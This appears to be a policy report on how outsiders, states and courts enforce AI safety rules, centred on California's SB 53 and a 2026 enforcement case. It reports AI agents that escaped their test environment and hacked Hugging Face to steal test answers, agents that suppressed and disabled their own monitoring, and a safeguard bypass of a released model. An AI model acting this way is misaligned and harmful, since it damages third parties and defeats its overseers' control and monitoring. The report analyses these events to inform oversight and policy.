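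In September 2026, Senate negotiators, including John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were working on a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A developer could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text by 14 September. When they do, it will matter whether the bill lets anyone else challenge a decision to allow a model's release, as the Clean Water Act lets citizens sue the EPA when it neglects a duty.

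Some Democrats in Congress want to strengthen private suits instead. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House member's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers for damages. Like the Future of Life Institute's bill, it addresses harm that has already happened.

The dispute over state AI laws was still unresolved at the end of November 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal attempt to override these laws since December 2025. It contends that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can override them by law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

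## What happened when outsiders accused AI developers in 2026?

By July 2026, California's SB 53 had been in effect for six months, and anyone could report a critical safety incident to the state. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers. State officials said the attack didn't meet the law's threshold for reporting, so most of what followed happened outside SB 53.

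### The victim noticed first

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had switched off the filters that stop its public products from attempting dangerous hacking and relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents. The agents found a software vulnerability, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test.

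Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It said they accessed five customer datasets, but no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and told the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter of 3 August from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts in other states. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a similar account, in which OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Finding out this way is embarrassing for OpenAI, but less damaging than having known and done nothing. California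 also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

Hugging Face could report the attack without access to OpenAI or knowledge of its safety rules, because the evidence was on Hugging Face's own servers. As an AI company, it also had the skills to reconstruct a complicated attack, which other targets may be less able to do. In a later lawsuit, four nonprofits listed a university's digital library and an Australian government health database among the systems that AI agents had entered or tried to enter.

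### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

OpenAI announced the attack on 21 July, but SB 53 had not required it to. The attack clearly didn't fit three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident. Nobody had stolen OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody had died or been hurt. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, includes cyberattacks by a model that no human is meaningfully supervising, but this attack fell far below the threshold for casualties or damage.

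The remaining kind, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, is harder to rule out. Deception doesn't count during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing for hacking, so that exception might not apply. Even if it didn't, someone would have to show that the agents escaped by deceiving OpenAI, not just by exploiting a software flaw, and that this revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

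*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) describes three proposed changes. The law would cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also have to protect, at every stage of development, against models that circumvent internal security.

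This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack without requiring an injury. But all three changes concern what developers must do, and in July it was the developer that didn't know about the attack. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Better monitoring might help them discover incidents sooner, but it wouldn't help with attacks it missed. For those, the state would need to read reports from victims, which SB 53 allows but doesn't require.

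### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, checked OpenAI's published documents for broken promises. Its first accusation, in February 2026, concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group believed this rating triggered extra safeguards under OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had no definitive test of that ability, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

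An outsider could not settle that dispute, because it depended on what the framework meant and on tests that OpenAI had run itself. The second accusation was much easier to check. Forlini (2026) reported it on 14 September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53. The framework committed the company to assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the reports it published with them contained no tiers.

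OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cybersecurity risk. That answers part of the accusation, but the Midas Project points out that the older framework doesn't include an assessment of loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had just illustrated.

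Any reader can confirm that OpenAI's reports don't include the tiers, but the claim that this broke the law is still only an allegation. Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers internally and left them out of its reports, or never assigned them. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

The two accusations differ mainly in how precise OpenAI's promise had been. A company could promise less to avoid the second kind of accusation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, made a similar point in February. He said the law sets a low floor because a company only has to follow a plan it has chosen for itself and describe that plan honestly.

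SB 53 gave the Midas Project no formal way to make either accusation, so it made both publicly. After the first, the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If the office responds the same way to the September accusation, the group will learn of any investigation only if the state announces it or sues.

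### Four nonprofits ask a court to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs were the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former Attorney General of New Jersey, filed the case for them.

The Midas Project had accused one company of breaking a specific promise, but the nonprofits went much further. They want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from independently conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They call five of the companies' practices unlawful, including the development of superintelligence.

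Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with evidence that was already public. It lists incidents from the news, such as a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In a filing for investors that same week, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

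These statements are good evidence that the companies knew of the risk, but weaker evidence that building a more capable model breaks any particular law. A judge who accepted the nonprofits' argument would also have to decide how capable a model may be, and neither Congress nor California has set a limit.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on 13 November that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

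### How a private group can sue in California

The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Despite its name, the law doesn't require the plaintiff to be a competitor. A practice counts as unlawful if it violates some other law, so people can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce statutes that give them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private company sue shops for selling cigarettes to children, although the criminal law against such sales did not provide for private suits.

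At that time, anyone could sue on the public's behalf without having been harmed. Some lawyers used the law to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. Critics make a similar complaint about the runoff cases under the Clean Water Act. In 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have suffered an injury and "lost money or property" because of the practice they are suing over.

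This test is stricter in one way than the federal rule on standing, which doesn't bind state courts. Neighbours who stopped swimming in a river had standing under the federal rule in the Laidlaw case, but they might not pass this test, which requires a loss of money or property. Fear of an AI catastrophe would not be enough either.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) may help the nonprofits. An association of doctors had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet the test by diverting resources in this way, if it does so to protect a mission it already had and not to prepare for the lawsuit. A group that already worked on AI safety could argue that it had to move staff onto the summer's incidents. But it would also have to show that the practices it is suing over caused the expense, which may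 be harder to show against some of the five companies than others. Hugging Face would have an easier case, because a company that has to investigate a break-in and repair the damage loses money directly.

SB 53 allows only the Attorney General to recover its civil penalties, but that may not block a private suit under the Unfair Competition Law, because private plaintiffs can't get civil penalties or damages under that law anyway. They can get only a court order and the return of money or property. An advocacy group that met the standing test could argue that ignoring a published safety framework is an unlawful business practice, and ask a judge to make the developer follow it.

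The wording of SB 53 gives that argument some support. It leaves existing legal remedies in place and, unlike California's consumer privacy law, doesn't expressly stop people from using violations as the basis for private suits under other laws. A developer would answer that the legislature chose one enforcer and didn't mean to let others enforce the law through other statutes. California courts reject unfair-competition claims that the legislature has clearly barred, but SB 53 is too new for them to have settled whether it bars such claims.

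LawAI expects the state to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce another AI statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but has no enforcement clause. LawAI thinks this enforcement would probably be at the Attorney General's discretion, so the example offers little support for private suits.

If private suits based on SB 53 succeeded, California would have something close to a citizen suit for AI safety without having voted for one. The filing rule suggests that few people would bring weak cases for profit, because the plaintiff would receive no share of a penalty and the developer could usually keep working while the case was pending. But another California law lets courts award legal costs to plaintiffs who win cases of broad public benefit, and a company might pay to settle, as the aluminium manufacturer did.

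### The Attorney General's case

In September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and his office served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. The office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites reports from about the same time suggesting that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to step up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

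By the time Bonta sued on 16 November, OpenAI had already admitted some of the facts. In a report on 26 August, it acknowledged that its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In October, it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

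Bonta also alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without proper safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about all this. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

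OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court had tested either side's account when Bonta filed the suit.

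The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. It doesn't cite SB 53, though a breach of SB 53 could be one of the "unlawful" practices behind the unfair-competition claim. But the suit doesn't depend on persuading a judge that the attack was a critical safety incident.

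Bonta can also seek more under the older law than under SB 53. He is asking for orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of money it obtained improperly, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation, in which case misleading 400 customers would bring the penalty against one defendant to $1 million.

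A state with a broad consumer protection law can therefore use it against an AI developer even when the state's AI safety law has a gap. But the outcome is uncertain because a judge will have to decide what "unfair" testing means. A breach of a clear reporting rule would be simpler to prove.

### Did the accusations cause the lawsuit?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | Fortune reports the Midas Project's first accusation |
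| 21 July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face attack |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general from other states write to OpenAI |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| September | Bonta announces an investigation |
| 14 September | Fortune reports the Midas Project's second accusation |
| 30 September | Bonta's office serves a subpoena |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits sue five companies |
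| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The state sued four days after the nonprofits did, but their suit almost certainly didn't cause the state's. Bonta's office had been investigating for about two months, and its lawyers could hardly have prepared such a case in four days. At most, the nonprofits might have affected the timing.

The Midas Project's influence is harder to judge. Its September accusation came in the same month as the investigation, and both the group and the state say that OpenAI failed to follow its own rules. However, Bonta's office described its investigation as a response to the Hugging Face attack, and the office had taken no public action in the seven months after the group's first accusation. The group may have given the investigators useful leads, or the investigators may have read the same documents themselves.

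Hugging Face has the best claim to have started the process that led to the state's lawsuit. OpenAI says it learned of the attack at the centre of the case from Hugging Face, the victim. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might have found it later, but SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. Even so, Hugging Face's discovery led to the lawsuit by way of the FBI, OpenAI's own announcement and extensive press coverage, and no law required officials to respond at any point.

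Outsiders also saw only part of the problem. Hugging Face knew about one attack, and the Midas Project knew what OpenAI had published. It took a state investigation to obtain the figure of more than 80 losses of control, and Bonta says OpenAI is still withholding details of the full set.

Private suits matter less when several public enforcers can act independently. The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August told it to preserve its records, asked it to stop the kind of hacking test that had gone wrong, and demanded that it not punish employees who reported problems. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one of them, Florida's James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. If California had done nothing, another state might have acted. But all of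 these officials were responding to an attack that had already made headlines, and none of them is known to have acted on the missing risk tiers.

California will publish yearly summaries from 2027, but they don't have to cover a watchdog's accusation that a developer has ignored its own framework. They may therefore not show whether such accusations lead to enforcement.

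## How far does evidence from other fields carry over to frontier AI?

How far the evidence from pollution, medicines, trade and fraud applies to frontier AI depends on whether AI shares the features that produced the results in those fields.

| | Clean Water Act suits | FDA petitions | Antidumping petitions | Paid informants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual filer | Environmental groups | Brand-name drug companies | Domestic producers | Employees and other insiders |
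| Source of evidence | The polluter's own public reports | Scientific argument, usually without the rival's data | The filer's sales records, then data the agencies collect | Inside knowledge |
| Effect of filing on the target | Legal costs, but the factory keeps running | Approval could wait for months | Importers pay deposits after a preliminary finding of dumping | Legal costs from a suit, little from a tip |
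| Reward | No bounty, but legal costs and settlement money | Time without a competitor | A duty on competing imports | 10 to 30 percent of the money recovered |
| Main screen | Notice period and standing | The FDA's ruling on each petition | Industry support and proof of injury | SEC staff choose among tips; the Justice Department can have suits dismissed |
| Main finding | Rare outside a few states; probably helped compliance | Mostly denied; some delayed generics | Mostly successful, under a broad definition of dumping | Exposed some very large frauds; many suits failed |

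Filings were most useful where the filer had specific evidence of a violation and gained little unless the accusation held up. Strategic filings were most common where the filer sold a competing product and the target had to wait while officials considered the case.

Comparing four systems can't prove that these features caused the results. FDA petitions differ from citizen suits in who files them, the evidence, the effect on the target and the law, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. Changes within one system are better evidence. When Congress began paying companies that supported antidumping petitions, the number of petitions rose by an estimated third, while the legal test for dumping stayed the same.

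### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can compare a factory's discharge reports with its permit, but much of the evidence about whether an AI developer followed the safety framework it wrote is confidential.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some of that secrecy is legitimate. But they find that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test, whether the results would hold elsewhere, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. An advocacy group that doubts a developer's test results is therefore more like a drug company that petitions the FDA without seeing its rival's data than an environmental group that has a discharge report.

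Discharge reports are also self-reports, since the factory takes the samples. They are good evidence because the law specifies what the factory must measure and sets the limits. When an AI developer makes an equally precise promise, outsiders can check it just as easily, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's missing risk tiers.

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to do the checking, with secure access to a developer's internal information. They describe four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best audits available today, which still rely heavily on what the company provides. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

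AI systems also change faster than factories, so an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. If an AI regulator took 150 days to rule on a petition, as the FDA is allowed to, the developer might already have replaced the model in question.

### A small industry of rivals

A small number of companies develop frontier models. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, considers this an advantage for regulators because they can follow frontier development without a huge increase in staff. This weakens one of the main arguments for private enforcement, that an agency can't closely watch everyone it regulates, such as every factory with a discharge permit. An AI regulator can easily keep track of who the frontier developers are, so it needs outsiders more for their expertise than to cover more companies.

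Many of the people with that expertise work for other developers. Unlike a drug company that can't see its rival's application, they can test a competitor's model as soon as it is on sale. Their employers may also gain more than anyone else if officials delay the competitor's next release.

How much a company gains by reporting another company depends on how the report affects the target. A report from a member of the public under California's SB 53 doesn't delay the target. In June 2026, however, the US government forced a leading model off the market about a day after other companies had raised concerns.

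### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Two days later, Amazon called Trump administration officials and shared a report on how it had got around those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies, unnamed in the article, also called officials. A source told Reuters that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, 2026).

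On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected partners. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the software flaws the model had found as minor and already known. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same flaws. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the bypass as an isolated problem when it should have fixed it or paused access. Anthropic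 gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, and she thought the government had overreacted to it.

Amazon's researchers were right that the bypass worked. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks it in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, to get the order lifted, the company promised to search for security problems itself, work on standards for later models and tell officials about any malicious use it found. None of this shows whether the bypass was dangerous enough to justify a shutdown.

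It also doesn't show that Amazon wanted to hurt a competitor. Amazon develops its own AI models, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. We know even less about the motives of the other five companies.

Whatever the motives, the episode is evidence that *D*, the gain from the investigation effect, can be large in AI. Anthropic's competitors had about two and a half weeks without Fable 5 on the market, and warning officials takes little more than a phone call. The FDA requires petitioners to disclose who is paying for the petition and when they learned of the problem. No such rules applied to these calls, and Anthropic said at the time that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass.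 Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law.

An administration official told Axios that any model at least as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration. If that became routine, a new AI model would be much like a generic drug awaiting approval, and a competitor could try to delay it in the same way.

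Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. As proposed, it would score how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Officials could then compare an outsider's report with something closer to a permit limit, though the companies most likely to face such reports would have helped to write the scale.

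Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet build a model whose safeguards are impossible to bypass. If it is right, any developer could accuse any other of having safeguards that can be bypassed. Fear of retaliation might then discourage developers from filing complaints for competitive advantage, but also from reporting a competitor's serious mistake.

### Developers in court

Developers have also sued each other, though not always over safety. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the case on 15 June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had already revised its complaint once, and the judge didn't let it do so again, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case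 Against OpenAI*. The ruling means that xAI's allegations were too weak to proceed, but it doesn't mean that xAI sued to harass a rival.

Safety disputes of this kind rarely reach a federal judge. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) examined 559 federal court opinions, issued up to April 2026, in which AI was part of the dispute. None were about certifying AI as safe, and only about 4 percent of the opinions the study classified concerned competition. Companies that sued most often claimed intellectual property infringement.

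This pattern may reflect the law more than companies' concerns. A company has a clear right to sue over a stolen secret, but not over a safety test its rival skipped. The count also leaves out state court cases, complaints to agencies and cases that ended without a written opinion.

Rivals might also cooperate too closely. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a September 2026 lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. This is only an allegation, but the risk of such suits could make developers wary of discussing each other's safety problems. Ball thinks they need a government or private intermediary to share safety information without breaking antitrust law.

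### How many false alarms are worth investigating?

If a regulator overlooks a factory that exceeds its permit, it can usually catch the factory later. An AI regulator may not get another chance to prevent a catastrophe, so it should be willing to investigate reports with weaker evidence.

Let *p* be the chance that a report is right, *L* the loss that an investigation would prevent if it is, and *K* the cost of investigating, including the cost to the target. An investigation is worthwhile when

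*pL > K*, or *p > K/L*

Suppose a pollution complaint costs $50,000 to investigate and concerns $100,000 of preventable damage. The regulator should investigate only if the complaint is more likely than not to be right. Now suppose an AI report costs $5 million to investigate and concerns a catastrophe that would do $1 billion of damage. The report needs only a 0.5 percent chance of being right to justify investigation, so the regulator could accept almost 200 false alarms for each real danger. If an investigation had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, the threshold would rise to 5 percent.

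Taking a model offline requires much stronger evidence. If a shutdown costs the developer and users $500 million, officials should order it only when the chance of preventing a billion-dollar catastrophe is above 50 percent. A shutdown can also make people less safe. Moussouris pointed out that defenders need AI to find flaws in their own software to keep up with attackers.

False alarms also use up the time of the few people who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and a regulator can't quickly hire more of them. Suppose an office receives 1,000 reports a year, ten of them about real dangers, and its experts can investigate 50. If they pick reports at random, they will find one real danger every two years on average. Now suppose a quick first check removes 90 percent of the false reports, but two of the ten real ones as well. If the experts pick 50 of the remaining 107 at random, they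 will find almost four real dangers a year on average. Even a regulator that is very worried about missing a catastrophe should therefore reject most of these reports quickly, and accept that it will sometimes reject a report of a real danger.

All the figures in these examples are invented. *p* is especially hard to estimate for AI because an AI regulator has no record of past warnings about catastrophes, whereas the FDA can look back at hundreds of petitions to see how often they raised a real problem.

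### Complaints written by AI

AI may also increase the number of false alarms by making complaints cheaper to write. Suppose a complainant gains $10,000 if a complaint succeeds and nothing otherwise, and writing it takes $2,000 of work. Filing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20 percent. If a chatbot reduces the work to $200, the threshold drops to 2 percent. Cheaper filing would also help people with strong cases who could not afford a lawyer.

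Complaints to the UK's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, and complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rose fivefold over the same period, Сизов (2026) reports in *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*. Ireland's data protection regulator has asked people to "submit something short and to the point" amid a surge in complaints written with AI, Brennan (2026) reports in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*.

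These increases don't show how much AI contributed. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or another reputable source blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a government service. Some German social courts, for example, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. Ten of the 84 cases concerned complaints to regulators.

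Schmitz and colleagues don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT was released. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of the cases, which makes it less likely that every attribution was mistaken. But the study included only surges that somebody had blamed on AI, so we can't use it to estimate how common such surges are.

Requests became more complex in 90 percent of the cases and more numerous in 60 percent. Some letters to the German courts were over 4,000 pages long. GAO thought that the thousands of pages in an antidumping petition might deter frivolous ones, but AI can now write much of that text cheaply, which weakens any trigger that relies on paperwork to discourage weak filings. Lupia and McCubbins gave the time or money a filer puts into a report as one reason to believe it, but a long, well-argued complaint is now weaker evidence of either.

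People can also use AI to fake evidence. In Brazil, some have tried to claim disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards is harder to fake, because officials can try it themselves.

Schmitz and colleagues think the services most at risk of surges are those that pay well and used to be difficult to apply to. People have less reason to file an unpaid report about an AI developer than to claim a benefit, but a large reward for informants would change that. Governments have responded to the surges with fees, limits on access and AI tools that help staff process requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to stop most surges, but warn that fees and similar obstacles deter poorer and more vulnerable people most.

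One recommendation is to check filers' identities, so that an agency can limit how many requests each person sends. Such a limit would have stopped two people from sending the SEC about 12,000 tips in one year. But an employee who fears retaliation may not report at all if the agency requires a name.

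## How should an AI incident-reporting system treat reports from outsiders?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has taken reports from the public for decades. In 2019 it received 75,267 complaints, found that 32,482 needed closer review, and opened 88 investigations, according to a government audit, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023). These figures show how much sorting public reports can require. A complaint could be valid without leading to its own investigation, because many drivers may report the same defect and manufacturers often recalled vehicles before the agency opened one.

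*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists how California triages AI incident information among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years. One of the report's contributors has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 allows but does not require the office to review reports from the public.

Developers' own monitoring will miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Some of those people may have worked for the companies, so the share from outsiders is unknown.

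### How NHTSA missed a deadly defect

Between 2003 and early 2014, the US auto safety regulator, NHTSA, received 9,266 complaints about vehicles that General Motors later recalled over a faulty ignition switch. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch, shut off the engine and disable the air bags. In June 2005 one driver sent the agency a letter saying that her car had shut off three times on the road and that a service manager had reproduced the fault with his knee. GM began the recall in February 2014. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

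The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) found weaknesses at almost every step. By 2014, one employee initially screened about 330 complaints a day, spending seconds on each and setting aside about 90 percent. Contractors had categorized one driver's account of the ignition fault as a headlight problem.

In 2007 GM gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which named the ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had failed. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, and neither noted the link. A legal duty to read every report wouldn't have helped in this case, because the agency needed reviewers who understood air bags. An AI agency will similarly need reviewers who understand AI models.

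### What to ask the filer

NHTSA's online form asked drivers to choose the affected part from 18 categories. The agency's screener estimated that 50 to 75 percent of complaints named the wrong part, and that about a quarter contained too little information to tell whether there was a safety problem. The form didn't accept photographs or police reports, whereas the Consumer Product Safety Commission's form accepted up to 25 files.

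An AI agency could ask what happened, when, and which model was involved, let people attach logs or transcripts, and have its staff classify the event. California instead asks filers to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a legal judgement that many victims can't make. A simpler form would bring in more reports and give staff more work. The agency would also have to store attachments securely, because some would contain working methods for getting around a model's safeguards.

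The agency that runs the system must decide whether filers have to give their names. Requiring names would help it limit repeat filers but could deter employees from reporting. With confidential reporting, the agency knows the filer's name but keeps it from the target of the report. Staff can then ask the filer follow-up questions, but a leak could end the filer's career. The agency could accept both confidential and anonymous reports, and act on an anonymous one only when its staff can check the evidence themselves.

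The form should also ask about the filer's interests. In December 2019, Brian Sparks, an investment adviser, petitioned NHTSA to recall Tesla cars over sudden acceleration. Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* reported that he had bet on Tesla's shares falling. According to NHTSA, Sparks identified 232 complaints, 203 of which reported crashes. The agency concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal in all the cases it examined. Sparks accepted the finding, according to Automotive Report's *US safety agency rejects petition to recall Tesla vehicles*.

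Asking only whether the filer competed with Tesla would not have revealed his interest. Filers should therefore give a sworn statement that covers any competing business, investments in the target, bets against its shares, payments for filing, and the date they learned of the problem. Honest filers could complete it in minutes. The agency should use the answers to decide which claims to check before relying on the report. It shouldn't reject a report because of the answers, since a report can be true even if the filer profits from it.

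### How much evidence to require

If the agency requires no evidence, it will spend much of its time on reports it can't check, but requiring proof of what went wrong inside a developer's systems will exclude almost every outsider. Long before anyone could explain how OpenAI's agents had escaped, Hugging Face could show that someone had attacked its servers.

A workable rule would require evidence of the event but not of its cause. Sufficient evidence could be server logs, instructions that let officials reproduce a dangerous output, or a published promise together with the document that should have fulfilled it. The law on antidumping petitions similarly requires only evidence the petitioner could reasonably get. The rule would still exclude some accurate reports, such as one from a user who saw a model do something alarming but didn't save the conversation. The agency could keep such reports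 and reconsider them if similar ones arrive.

### Sorting by severity

NHTSA gives potential defects a red, yellow or green rating based on severity and frequency, and a separate priority score. The 2023 audit examined 182 issues under review and found that 74 of them, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks, had no priority score. It also followed ten of the highest-scoring issues and found that the agency was still reviewing five of them more than eight months later.

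An agency should sort reports about AI first by the worst plausible harm and whether it is still happening, then by the strength of the evidence. An attack in progress needs attention within hours, whereas a missing section in a safety report can wait a few weeks. How often a problem is reported would be a poor guide to its priority. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that public databases are more likely to record a dramatic chatbot failure in English than a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in another country. A government portal would probably have the same bias. AI also makes it easy to send many versions of one complaint, and the first sign of a catastrophic risk may be a single report.

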